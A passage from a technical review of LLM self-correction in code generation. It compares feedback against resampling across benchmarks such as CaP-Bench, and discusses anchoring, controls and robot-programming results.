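GPT-4o writes the critique as either a novice or an expert. The novice mostly restates the other messages in words and may give bad advice. The expert compares the model's program with a correct reference solution and explains what to change. Han and colleagues checked that the expert critique did not leak the reference code, but because the expert can see the solution, it still has information that no compiler or test report contains.

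The benchmark uses 1,140 problems, with an average of 5.6 tests each, and allows ten rounds of feedback. The table shows results for three models that received compiler messages and expert critique but no test results. The last column is the recovery rate, assuming no revision broke a correct program.

| Model | First attempt (%) | After ten rounds (%) | Implied recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 21.8 | 55.2 | 43 |
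| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 35.2 | 83.1 | 74 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 46.0 | 92.5 | 86 |

With the help of the critique, both small models beat 51.1%, the best single-attempt score any model had reached on these problems at the time. That is a large effect, but some of it is due to GPT-4o and the reference solution. Although the two small models are nearly the same size and had the same kind of critic, one recovered far more of its failures than the other. How much feedback helps therefore depends on the model that receives it as well as on the feedback's quality.

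The ranking of the 21 models changed with the combination of feedback they received. Models trained with only one combination had trouble using others. Models that needed few rounds for the problems they solved did not always solve the most problems. All of these models, including GPT-4o and the early DeepSeek-R1 variants, are now out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The effect of feedback on rankings is a more lasting concern, because a benchmark with a single kind of feedback cannot detect it.

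Han and colleagues also built a cheaper version, ConvCodeBench, which replays recorded conversations. Each model receives faulty programs written by CodeLlama 7B and the feedback on them, and must repair the programs. This gives every model the same failures, which is one of the remedies for unequal recovery rates. Rankings on the recorded version correlated strongly with those on the live one (0.82 to 0.99, where 1 means the same order). Recordings from a weak model work best because its programs still contain faults after several rounds.

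### Which errors models repair

Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, sorted failures by type of error. They took 32 problems from the programming site LeetCode that models had often failed, and gave four models up to ten attempts at each in Python and in Java. After a compile or runtime error, the model received the error message. After a wrong answer, it received the failing input, the expected output and its own output. When a program ran too long, the model received only a notice and a request to make the algorithm faster.

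Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The other two, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini, are not. Newer models have replaced all four. Adding up the results for both languages gives the following repairs:

| Error | All models | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile error | 15 of 17 (88%) | 10 of 11 | 5 of 6 |
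| Runtime error | 28 of 46 (61%) | 24 of 30 | 4 of 16 |
| Wrong answer | 407 of 1,184 (34%) | 163 of 292 (56%) | 244 of 892 (27%) |
| Time limit exceeded | 46 of 230 (20%) | 25 of 111 (23%) | 21 of 119 (18%) |
| Memory limit exceeded | 4 of 12 (33%) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 9 |

A "repair" here means that the next attempt passed more tests, even if it still failed the problem. This definition favours compile errors. A program that does not compile passes no tests, so the next one needs to pass only one to count as a repair. An improvement by o4-mini from 98.3% to 99.1% of the tests on one problem also counted as a repair, although the model needed a third attempt to solve the problem.

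Zhang and Kothari conclude that syntax and runtime errors are much easier to fix than logic errors. For runtime errors, this holds only in Python, where models repaired 24 of 29, compared with 4 of 17 in Java. Ten of the Java errors came from GPT-4.1 mini, which repaired none. Since each failed attempt adds another error to the count, those ten could come from very few problems.

The reasoning models repaired wrong answers about twice as often as the others, but they had almost no advantage when a program was too slow. Zhang and Kothari say slow programs were rarely repaired because redesigning an algorithm is difficult. The error messages may also explain the low repair rate, since a wrong-answer message contains a specific case to reason about, while the time-limit message doesn't identify the slow input or the slow part of the code. The study can't separate these explanations because the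 type of error and the detail of the message vary together. Repeating it with messages that report where the program spent its time would help separate them.

The time-limit message may work mainly as an instruction to write faster code. In a separate test on 200 problems, Zhang and Kothari added the same request for a faster algorithm to the first prompt, before any failure, and the number of Java programs that ran too long fell for all four models. On one problem, though, repeating the request didn't help DeepSeek-R1, which exceeded the time limit in all ten attempts while passing more than 99% of the tests. By the sixth attempt, it had rewritten a slow loop in another form that did much the same work.

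The error types also say nothing about whether a message helped more than another try would have, which requires a separate comparison.

### CaP-Bench: eight versions of the same robot tasks

Robot tasks, unlike most programming problems, need images because a program's success depends on where objects end up. CaP-Bench, the benchmark within CaP-X, tests models that write Python programs to control a simulated robot. Its seven tasks are lifting a cube, stacking two cubes, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, rearranging a stack, lifting an object with two arms and handing an object from one arm to the other.

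Fu and colleagues report results for 12 models, although their list contains 13 names. The strongest were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since overtaken all of those tested. Models had 100 trials per task in each tier they entered, but text-only models could not enter M2, the tier that supplies camera images. The eight tiers differ in what the model can see and which functions it can call:

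| Tier | Programs per trial | Object positions | Robot functions | Feedback between programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | One | Exact, from the simulator | High-level | None |
| S2 | One | Estimated from camera data | High-level | None |
| S3 | One | Estimated | Low-level, with usage examples | None |
| S4 | One | Estimated | Low-level, without examples | None |
| M1 | Several | Estimated | High-level | Printed output and error traces |
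| M2 | Several | Estimated | High-level | As in M1, plus the current camera image |
| M3 | Several | Estimated | High-level | As in M1, plus a text description of the scene and its changes |
| M4 | Several | Estimated | Low-level, with usage examples | As in M3 |

Some pairs of tiers isolate a single factor. S1 and S2 differ only in the quality of perception, and S3 and S4 only in the usage examples. M1 adds further turns and traces to S2. M2 adds images to M1, and M3 adds descriptions. Other pairs differ in more than one factor. Moving from S2 to S3 removes the high-level functions but adds usage examples, so the examples may offset part of the drop in success.

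State persists throughout a trial, so if the first program knocks over a cube, the second starts with the cube still knocked over.

The models attempted the rearranging task only in the multi-turn tiers. With a short prompt and no view of the scene, they failed because their programs did not first check how the cubes were arranged. The single-turn and multi-turn averages therefore cover slightly different sets of tasks.

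### How much the human-designed functions contribute

A high-level function packs many steps into one call. To find a grasp for the red cube in S2, the model calls one function with the words "red cube". In S3 it has to take a camera image, find the cube in it, plan possible grasps, choose one, and convert the result from the camera's coordinates to the robot's. This takes about 30 lines of code instead of one, and each step can go wrong.

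Average success rose steadily from S4 to S1. Programs at the lower levels crashed more often, but crashes explain only part of the difference. Fu (2026), in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning*, a dissertation that includes this work, explains that the difference affects how to interpret earlier results. When a robot succeeds because a model called a function such as "pick and place", it is unclear whether the model or the engineers who wrote the function deserve the credit.

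For comparison, seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years of experience in robot programming, wrote programs with the same functions. Their programs succeeded in 88.5% of single-turn trials on average, while the best models reached a little over 30%, about 56 percentage points less. But the people had feedback during development. They ran their programs, read the traces and debugged them for up to a day on the simple tasks and for two to three weeks on peg insertion and the handover. The models in S4 had to write a program without running anything. The gap therefore reflects differences in both skill and access to feedback, and the 88.5% is better read as an estimate of what a fixed program can achieve than as the success rate of a person's first attempt.

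Feedback can make up for missing high-level functions, at least for one strong model. Gemini 3 Pro did better with low-level functions and descriptions (M4) than with high-level functions and a single program (S2), and could match the results it got with high-level functions and descriptions (M3).

### Traces help, images hurt, descriptions help more

Printed output and error traces raised success for most models. This gain is measured from S2 to M1, so it includes the benefit of having more turns. Agents in M1 could not see the scene, so the successful ones wrote programs to measure it. For instance, they printed the positions of objects and compared the heights of two cubes to confirm that one was on top of the other.

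Adding the camera image (M2) lowered success relative to traces alone (M1). This is surprising because agents in M2 still received everything that agents in M1 did. Replacing the image with text written by a separate vision-language model raised success above both M1 and M2, for open and closed models. The vision-language model describes the scene before the first program. After each later turn, it compares the new image with the previous one and reports what has changed.

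Descriptions make trials longer. In 20 trials of cube stacking with Gemini 3 Pro, the average trial lasted 20 seconds in S2, 61 seconds in M1 and 114 seconds in M3. On this task, the three strongest models usually succeeded with their first program and used later turns to recover from failures, so there was often no error for the feedback to correct.

### Why might images lower success?

Fu and colleagues suggest that models find it hard to use an image while writing a program because they have rarely been trained on code and images of physical tasks together. None of the eight tiers tests this hypothesis directly.

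The success of descriptions is only limited evidence that text works better than images, because M3 differs from M2 in more than the format of the feedback. Each coding model interprets the image itself in M2, whereas Gemini 3 Pro interprets it for all of them in M3, so weaker models get help from a stronger one. Gemini 3 Pro also knows the task and selects the relevant details.

Most importantly, the description reports whether the agent has completed the task. Agents in M1 and M2 have to judge this themselves, and if they are wrong, they may stop too early or disturb a finished stack. A correct verdict could raise success even if the rest of the description were useless. Fu and colleagues list inaccurate checks of task completion among the failures they observed, so the verdict could matter a good deal.

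Image descriptions can also contain part of the plan. In one test, a real robot had to put a blue cube on a yellow one. The blue cube was at the bottom of a tower, with the yellow cube above it and a green cube on top. Before the agent wrote any code, the describing model produced a description that included the steps the robot would probably have to take: remove the green cube, then the yellow one, and finally rearrange them.

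Results for Gemini 3 Pro are the most useful here because the same model writes the code and the descriptions. If descriptions beat images for Gemini too, poor image recognition cannot be the whole explanation, since the model can extract the information in a separate call but makes worse use of the image while programming. That would fit the training hypothesis, but also the simpler explanation that the separate call helps because its prompt includes instructions to make a comparison and give a verdict, while M2 supplies only the image.

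Images could also do harm by replacing better evidence. Agents with images or descriptions had less need to print and check object positions, although they still did so. A measured height is more precise than an impression from a picture, so an agent that trusts the picture may miss a failed grasp. But descriptions raised success even though they also reduced the need to measure. If images do harm in this way, something else in the descriptions, such as the verdict, must have outweighed the same harm.

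Results from robot policies that do not write code give some support to the training hypothesis. *RoboThink* (2026) added text feedback about a robot's movements to the instructions of a learned control policy. Without suitable training, the feedback lowered success because the policy reacted to the presence of the text rather than its content. In a test with perfect feedback, success stayed at or below 22% when training left out the feedback text and reached about 80% when training included it. Even correct information can therefore hurt a system that has not learned to use it. Because the harmful feedback was text, the result suggests a general problem with unfamiliar input rather than one specific to images.

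*CaPtain* (2026) trains a small vision-language model on the kind of loop that CaP-Bench uses. The model writes Python to control a robot, receives text reports on what happened and can request up to four camera images with each piece of code. The training includes practice at recovering from mistakes. To confirm the hypothesis, the evidence would have to show that adding images to text reports lowers success before training and raises it afterwards. Better overall success would not be enough, since the model could simply have become a better robot programmer.

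A simpler experiment could test the role of the verdict by giving one group of agents images plus the verdict and another group descriptions without it. If the first group caught up with M3, the benefit would come mainly from being told when to stop. If the second group kept its lead over M2, the text itself would account for more of the benefit.

### CaP-Agent0 and the human programs

Fu and colleagues used these findings to build CaP-Agent0, a harness that needs no further model training. It works with low-level functions and adds three things to the basic loop. One model describes the scene, as in M3 and M4. A library provides nine helper functions, such as one that selects a grasp from above. At each turn, the harness collects nine candidate programs from either one model or three, and a coding model combines them into one.

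CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. The table shows the percentage of successful trials for the version with three models. The second row shows the results with an added prompt that tells the agent to act as a sceptical debugger and demand explicit evidence before declaring the task complete.

| Version | Lift | Stack | Wipe | Peg | Rearrange | Two-arm lift | Handover | Average |
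|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models | 97 | 98 | 100 | 0 | 89 | 74 | 20 | 68.3 |
| With debugging prompt | 94 | 100 | 98 | 0 | 88 | 66 | 12 | 65.4 |

The average remains about 20 points below the human reference of 88.5%. Peg insertion failed in every trial. Fu and colleagues note that such robot programs are weak at tasks that need continuous adjustment during contact. Here a program runs to completion before the agent receives the next observation, which may come too late to correct a slipping peg. The debugging prompt did not help either, so telling an agent to check more carefully did not make up for the lack of better information.

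The match on four tasks is also between human-written scripts that run once and CaP-Agent0, which can look at the result and try again. That comparison is fair for someone who wants a working robot, but it does not show that the models write better robot code than people do.

Not all of the improvement comes from feedback. Programs that combined several candidates tended to include fallbacks from the start, such as a second way to grasp an object if the planner found no grasp. As a result, CaP-Agent0 needed fewer turns than M4. In terms of the earlier formula, combining candidates probably raised first-attempt success, p, as well as recovery, r.

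The library's functions came from successful programs on the same seven tasks. They perform general operations such as converting coordinates, but tests on other tasks better show how far the method carries over. On 30 tasks from LIBERO-PRO, which changes the positions of objects or the instructions, CaP-Agent0 succeeded in about 18% of trials on average. Some failures came from the tools. When asked to find a can of alphabet soup, the image-segmentation model often selected the tomato sauce. The robot also knocked over neighbouring objects because its motion planning did not account for collisions. Feedback can reveal such a failure, but the agent may have no function that avoids it.

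Feedback was more useful in two tasks in which a mobile robot had to find an object and pick it up. The table compares CaP-Agent0 with the human scripts and with single programs by a model in S3, using 25 trials per task:

| Task | Human script | Single program (S3) | CaP-Agent0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a radio | 36% | 24% | 56% |
| Pick up a soda can | 72% | 32% | 72% |

The robot often lost sight of the radio when it came too close, but CaP-Agent0 could move the robot to get a better view. CaP-Agent0 could also plan a new grasp when the can fell over. On the radio task, it had five more successes than the human script, but with only 25 trials.

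Training can also remove some mistakes before any feedback is needed. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, the model whose program never picked up the red cube, by rewarding programs that completed the task in simulation. They trained it with exact object positions, because noisy perception can make a correct program fail and so give a misleading reward. They then tested it with positions estimated from camera data and one program per trial. Success at stacking rose from 4% to 44%, compared with 73% for the human program. In their example, the trained model's program grasps the red cube first and calculates the stacking height from the sizes of both cubes.

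## Telling self-correction apart from simply trying again

Models usually solve more tasks when they get feedback and another attempt, but some of that improvement would happen without the feedback, because a model that failed a task may solve it on the next try by chance.

Suppose that a model has an 80% chance of success per try on half of the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. Out of 100 tasks, it fails about 10 of the easier ones and 45 of the harder ones on the first attempt. If it tries these 55 again with the original prompt, it solves about 8 of the easier tasks and 4.5 of the harder ones. That is a recovery rate of 12.5/55, or about 23%, although the model has learned nothing about its mistakes. In general, if q is the chance of success per try on a task, resampling once recovers this share of the first-attempt failures, where E is the average over all tasks:

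$$\text{recovery@}1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}{\mathbb{E}[1-q]}$$

With five retries, recovery in the example reaches 52%, and total success rises from 45% to 73%. The success curve flattens because the easier tasks are solved first. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* found that the first two of four repair rounds produced 76% to 95% of the total gain. In the example, the first two of four resampling rounds produce 71% of the gain. A curve that rises quickly and then levels off is therefore weak evidence that a model is correcting itself.

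Some recent benchmarks report only such a curve. In *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrote programs that solve partial differential equations. Its pass rate with one software library rose from 46.0% to 59.8% when it could make up to three attempts with execution feedback. If no revision broke a working program, the model fixed about a quarter of its initial failures, whereas resampling alone would fix a third in the example above. The benchmark compares three attempts with one, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the feedback. CaP-Bench's gains from error traces are ambiguous for the same reason.

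### Five controls

Each control removes one possible source of the gain:

| Control | What changes | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling at equal budget | The model gets the original prompt again | The benefit of feedback beyond another try |
| Bare notice | The model learns only that its program was wrong | The value of the diagnosis |
| Mismatched feedback | The feedback comes from another failure | Whether feedback has to fit the current failure |
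| Fixed advice from the start | The model gets the same advice before its first attempt | Whether the model has to fail first |
| Editing or rewriting | The model revises the old program or writes a new one | The effect of building on the old code |

An equal budget can mean the same number of attempts or the same number of tokens. Feedback makes prompts longer, so self-correction can outperform resampling at equal attempts but do worse at equal tokens. Both methods should also use the same sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely next token, so resampling would mostly return the same program. Both methods need the same access to the tests. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) defines two versions of sequential refinement for this reason. If tests are available, the agent sees their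 results and the procedure returns any attempt that passed; otherwise, it returns the last attempt.

Some bare failure notices include the failed program, and others don't. When the program is included, comparing the notice with resampling shows the effect of giving the model its own code again, and comparing it with full feedback shows how much the diagnosis helps.

Mismatched feedback can come from an unrelated problem, which removes everything useful, or from another failure on the same task, which may still contain good advice about the task. Mismatched feedback can also mislead. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), a study of agents that look up evidence with tools, therefore compares faithful evidence, misleading evidence and no evidence. Without the no-evidence condition, a gap between the other two could arise because faithful evidence helps or because misleading evidence harms.

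Giving a model fixed advice only after its first failure tests whether advice has to adapt to each failure, but not whether the model needed to fail before it could use the advice.

The effect of editing is hard to isolate because a prompt that shows the old program usually also asks the model to revise it. Separating the two effects requires four conditions that combine showing or omitting the old program with asking or not asking for a revision. *OPERA* (2026), which tests language models on simulated optical experiments, uses this kind of design to separate the effect of feedback type from that of the instruction. Omitting the old program may still leave some of its code in the prompt, because an error trace quotes the line that failed, as *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) points out.

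### Early tests, 2023 and 2024

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) made resampling at equal budget the standard comparison. The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Code Llama explain why a program had failed and then write a repair. They counted each first program and each repair as one sample, and compared the result with the same number of independent samples.

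The outcome depended on the split between first programs and repairs. On programming problems from the APPS dataset, GPT-4 wrote 10 programs and repaired each once, for up to 20 programs in total. This succeeded 1.05 times as often as 20 independent samples. With 2 first programs and 10 repairs of each, the ratio was 0.97. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a more varied set of first programs is more likely to include one close to correct.

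They also found that poor explanations limited repair. In a test of only 40 programs, GPT-4 repaired 33.3% of its failed programs when it used its own explanations and 52.6% with explanations by human programmers. In a manual check, 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations were clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 written by people.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, removed outside feedback. Reitich's analysis used their GPT-4 results on mathematics problems. The score fell when the model reviewed all its answers and rose only when the experimenters used the known solutions to protect the correct ones. Earlier studies that reported gains from self-correction had used this kind of help, which is unavailable when nobody knows the answer.

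Huang and colleagues also ran an early version of the fixed-advice control on a published method that asked models to write text using 20 to 30 given words, then find and add any missing ones. In a replication with GPT-3.5, self-correction raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1%. But the first prompt had not clearly said that every word was required. When Huang and colleagues added that instruction to the first prompt, the first attempt reached 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the share to 75.1%. The earlier gain had come from an instruction the model could have received at the start.

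Training can change how much feedback helps. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 models with reinforcement learning to solve competition problems in up to three attempts. Before training, the 70B model solved about as many problems in three attempts with feedback (27.4%) as with three independent samples (26.2%). GPT-4o, which they did not train, did slightly worse with feedback (24.3% against 25.3%). After training, the 70B model solved 40.1% with feedback and 30.3% with independent samples.

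Gehring and colleagues tested whether the trained models used the content of the feedback by replacing it with the test results of a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. The models then repaired fewer programs, and the gap widened when they had more turns. But the chance that at least one of ten episodes would succeed fell only slightly. The team infers that, with mismatched feedback, the models tried varied programs one after another, and some were correct. Training had apparently taught the models both to use feedback and to vary their attempts more, and only the mismatched feedback could separate the two effects.

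### Short Python problems in 2026

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (April 2026) compared repair with resampling on HumanEval's 164 problems. Each model had up to five attempts:

| Model | Solved with repair (%) | Solved with resampling (%) | Repair tokens | Resampling tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8 | 79.9 | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6 | 86.0 | 155,000 | 255,000 |
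| Qwen3 32B | 92.7 | 92.7 | 102,000 | 223,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3 | 90.9 | 112,000 | 231,000 |

Resampling worked better for the smallest model. Repair worked better for two of the other three models and tied with resampling for the third. According to the study, this suggests that capable models benefit more from error messages. However, the models repaired at temperature 0 and resampled at temperature 0.8, so the two conditions differ in more than feedback, a limitation acknowledged in the study.

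The differences are also small. Llama 3.3 70B solved four more problems with repair, but its first-attempt score varied by five problems (81.1% to 84.1%) across three separate sessions at temperature 0, even though the first prompt was the same. A rerun could therefore erase that four-problem difference.

Repair used fewer tokens in total partly because it stopped at the first correct program, so Llama 3.3 70B wrote only 236 programs. Resampling drew five programs for every problem, 820 in total. Resampling used fewer than 300 tokens per program, so it would probably have used fewer tokens than repair if it had also stopped at the first success.

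Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, used the same temperature for every retry. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder attempted 378 Python problems, with up to eight retries after a failure. The bare notice included the failed program, test feedback added the failing input with the expected and actual results, and reflection also asked the model to explain the fault before rewriting. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

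| Model | First attempt | Resampling | Bare notice | Test feedback | Feedback and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7B | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

Whether test feedback appears to help the 1.5B model depends on the baseline. It scored 12.2 points higher than a single attempt but 6.1 points lower than resampling. At 7B, resampling and the feedback methods were statistically tied, although reflection used 2.5 times as many output tokens. Real test results were not measurably better than the bare notice at any model size.

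Verma attributes the losses to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an earlier answer. Models that saw their failed program returned a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% under resampling. Longer prompts were probably not the cause, because adding two solved examples from other problems had no significant effect.

Across six model configurations, the loss from the bare notice was smaller when the model's first-attempt score was higher, with a correlation of 0.96. Verma concludes that anchoring does less harm when the first attempt is better. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a model that fails fewer tasks has fewer to retry, so a bad retry method can do less harm. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B lost 13.8 points after failing 80% of the tasks, and Qwen 3B lost 6.9 after failing 40%. Measured over the failed tasks alone, both lost about 17 points. The same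 calculation gives 11 points for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and 7 for Qwen 7B, so the loss does shrink at around 7B, but less steeply than the correlation suggests.

The content of feedback did matter in an earlier experiment. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 cases where eight earlier programs had all failed. Each method had four more attempts. Resampling solved 26 cases, and showing the model only its failed program solved 8. Adding the facts from the failed tests raised this to 26, whereas adding generic text in the same format raised it to 11. The facts made up for the harm of showing the failed program, but the combination only matched resampling. The evidence that the facts help is also fragile. Their advantage over generic text reversed in a small separate sample, and in later experiments execution traces did no better than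 uninformative text.

A more specific diagnosis seems to help more. In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), models translated English requirements into formal logic. Their accuracy was 9.6 to 26.5 points higher when they were told which part of a formula was faulty than when they were told only that it was wrong. The largest differences were in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, so small models can use a diagnosis. This comparison does not show whether revising with a diagnosis beats resampling, because the models revised an earlier formula in both conditions.

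*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why locating the error matters. Ruling out one complete failed attempt hardly narrows the search, but finding its first wrong step rules out every solution that begins the same way. For example, suppose a solution consists of ten choices with two options each, which makes 1,024 combinations. Learning that one combination is wrong eliminates only that combination, while learning that its first two choices cannot lead to a correct solution eliminates 256. A failed test often reveals a symptom but not the wrong step, which the model still has to find.

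It also matters who supplies the diagnosis. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) compared unguided retries with retries based on the model's own feedback. Over ten attempts, self-feedback changed average accuracy by between −1.2 and +8.7 points, depending on the task set. Feedback from the best available teacher model for each student added 9.2 to 16.6 points. As with the human explanations in 2023, the larger gains came from information from outside the model.

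### One set of 252 robot failures

In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) applied most of these controls to the same robot tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B received text descriptions of the scene, but no images, and wrote Python programs to make a simulated arm lift a cube or stack one cube on another. Of its 360 first programs, 18.9% succeeded. Aphale and Singh excluded failures caused by the infrastructure, set aside 40 others to develop the method, and used the remaining 252 as the starting point for every method they tested.

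Each method used reset-and-retry with up to five retries. A set of rules gave each failure one of 14 labels, such as "object not lifted". The label selected a prewritten text with a diagnosis and short instructions, such as to lift the object after grasping it. The model wrote each new program without seeing the old one, except in the editing condition.

| Condition | Failures recovered within five retries (%) |
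|---|---|
| Feedback for the observed failure | 85.3 |
| Feedback from a failure with a different label | 86.1 |
| One fixed text per task, after the first failure | 86.1 |
| Resampling | 68.3 |
| Rules repeated from the original prompt | 61.1 |
| Editing the old program, with feedback for the observed failure | 21.4 |

Chance can explain nearly all of the recovery under resampling. If every retry had the same 18.9% chance of success as the first attempt, five retries would recover 65% of the failures, close to the observed 68.3%. If an evaluation had reported only the rise from 18.9%, readers could have mistaken this for strong self-correction.

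Template feedback recovered 17.1 points more than resampling (95% confidence interval 9.9 to 24.2). The advantage was similar when both methods had the same number of tokens, at 15.9 points with 2,000 tokens and 14.7 with 5,000, so the feedback did more than provide extra attempts.

But the feedback did not have to describe the failure that had just happened in order to help. The difference between matched feedback and feedback with another label was −0.8 points, with an interval from −6.3 to +4.8, so a small benefit from matching is still possible. Feedback with another label probably helped because both tasks involve the same few steps and the templates contain generally useful advice. For example, a reminder to grasp the centre of the cube can help even if the last program failed because it released the cube too early.

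This result applies to coarse labels. A trace with measured positions could contain details that a template for another failure would lack. The result is also consistent with *RLEF*, where the random feedback came from an unrelated problem and so contained no useful advice about the task.

Aphale and Singh tested advice from the start in a separate experiment with 700 new scenes. With the fixed text in the first prompt, first-attempt success was 36.9%, compared with 19.3% for the standard prompt. After up to six attempts, the percentages of scenes solved were:

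| Method | Solved within six attempts (%) | Tokens per solved scene |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed advice from the start | 92.4 | 2,087 |
| Fixed advice after the first failure | 90.1 | 2,564 |
| Feedback for the observed failure | 89.6 | 2,578 |
| Resampling | 73.1 | 3,623 |

The 2.8-point lead over failure-specific feedback was not statistically significant, but the result suggests that the model could benefit from the advice without failing first. The prompt with advice also had a longer instruction for writing the program and a header that said attempt 0 had failed, although the model had not yet made an attempt. Some of the gain on the first attempt may come from these differences.

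Editing was by far the worst method. Five rounds of editing recovered 21.4% of the failures, little more than the 18.9% success rate of a single new program. This agrees with the anchoring that Verma measured, and Aphale and Singh also found that edited programs changed less than fresh ones. But the editing condition both changed the instruction and showed the old code, so either could have caused the low recovery.

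Additional text could also lower recovery. In earlier runs with different prompt wording, uninformative text about as long as the feedback lowered recovery by 29.8 points compared with resampling, and supplying all the task's compatible templates at once lowered it by 36.1 points. The benefit therefore depended on the advice being short and relevant.

Advice that suits one task can fail on another. To place a nut on a peg, the robot had to grip the nut by the rim, but the advice in the template for a failed grasp was to grip the centre. Template feedback recovered 82.5% of 40 failures, while resampling recovered 97.5%, a difference of 15 percentage points (interval 2.5 to 27.5). An average over all tasks could hide such a reversal, so evaluators should check that their advice fits each task.

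Template feedback beat resampling by an average of 18.1 points across seven settings with 3B and 7B models. The 32B version of Qwen2.5-Coder lifted the cube on its first attempt in all 80 scenes, but its first attempt at stacking the cubes failed in 55 of 160. Feedback and resampling each recovered the same 52 of those failures. This tie does not show that feedback is useless to a larger model, because only three failures were left to recover.

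### Do the results apply to stronger models?

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on tasks that require only one short program. Stronger models may diagnose errors better, and their failed programs may be closer to correct. Zhang and Kothari found that reasoning models kept improving over several rounds of feedback, while other models often levelled off after one or two. Reasoning models may make better use of feedback, but a higher chance of success on each new try could also produce this pattern.

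Anchoring also occurs in larger models. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models reasoned much less when the prompt contained earlier solutions. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept failing the same public test and submitted the same program as its fifth, seventh and eighth solutions, despite receiving the error each time. This single example does not show how common such repetition is.

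In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, on 200 repository tasks from SWE-bench. In one condition, the prompt told the agents not to run the project's tests, and the software needed to run them was missing. This lowered the share of tasks solved by only 1.25 percentage points on average, which was not statistically significant. Claude Code solved 63% or 64% of tasks depending on the condition, and used less than half as many tokens when it couldn't run the tests.

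The agents often had little feedback to act on. They finished 54% to 66% of the tasks with a single edit. Of the patches that failed the official tests, 81% to 100% had passed the checks the agents ran, so execution had given the agents no reason to revise them. The models may also have remembered some fixes from training. Lin and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, whose training data predates SWE-bench Verified, and it solved 10% of tasks with or without execution. The experiment measures the value of running code within one attempt, so it does not compare repair with starting again.

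Other recent studies make that comparison outside ordinary programming. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), models wrote plans for systems with uncertain outcomes, and a verifier checked the plans. On randomly generated grids, verifier feedback raised the share of cases with a verified plan by about 14 percentage points over independent restarts under the same limits. The study contrasts this result with earlier work on deterministic tasks, where resampling did as well as error feedback. A separate repair step helped GPT-6 Luna on one of the two groups of test cases and another model on neither. On the browser tasks of *VRL-Bench*, both methods with memory also beat plain retries.

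The number of attempts allowed can also determine which method does better. *ReAPO* (2026) compared independent attempts with pairs of attempts in which the second used a verifier's verdict on the first. On competition mathematics with a 1.7B model, independent attempts did slightly better when very few responses were allowed, but the pairs matched the success of 2,048 independent attempts with about 1.7 times fewer responses. A test that allows only five attempts could therefore favour independent attempts on a task where feedback would do better if more were allowed.

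Task difficulty limits how far the small-model results carry over. Resampling works well when a model already has a fair chance of success, such as the 19% per try on the cube tasks. If the chance is 1%, five retries recover about 5% of failures, and a good diagnosis could make a much larger difference. Starting again also discards more work when an attempt takes hours and produces thousands of lines of code. Most of that code may be correct, so anchoring to it could be useful.

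None of these studies runs all five controls on the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Such a test would need tasks that these models still fail often, with many failures remaining after resampling. Otherwise the models would reach the same ceiling as the 32B model did on the stacking task.

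## Isolating planning failures

Controls such as resampling measure how much feedback helps, but they don't identify what went wrong in the failed attempt. Reading the transcript often doesn't identify it either, because different faults can produce the same action.

### Why a transcript does not identify the cause

Suppose an agent has to turn the list A, B, C, D, E into A, C, E. Its only command removes the item at a given position, counting from zero, and each removal moves the later items down by one. The agent correctly removes B from position 1, which moves D from position 3 to position 2. It then removes the item at position 3, which is now E. The agent may have wrongly planned to remove E, planned to remove D but lost track of the list, or known D's position but written the wrong number. The command is identical in all three cases. The agent's written reasoning may offer a clue, but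 *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* (Kumar and Cohen, 2026) notes that such explanations need not match the computation that produced the action.

Later mistakes in the same transcript are even less informative. Once a plan sends an agent through a wall, the agent's position is undefined, so Kumar and Cohen analyse a plan only up to its first invalid step. They also distinguish valid plans, which break no rules, from successful plans, which are valid and reach the goal. With a structured prompt, DeepSeek V3 produced valid plans 40% of the time and successful plans 33% of the time on a small two-room grid. Most failures therefore involved a broken rule, even though the prompt contained the map.

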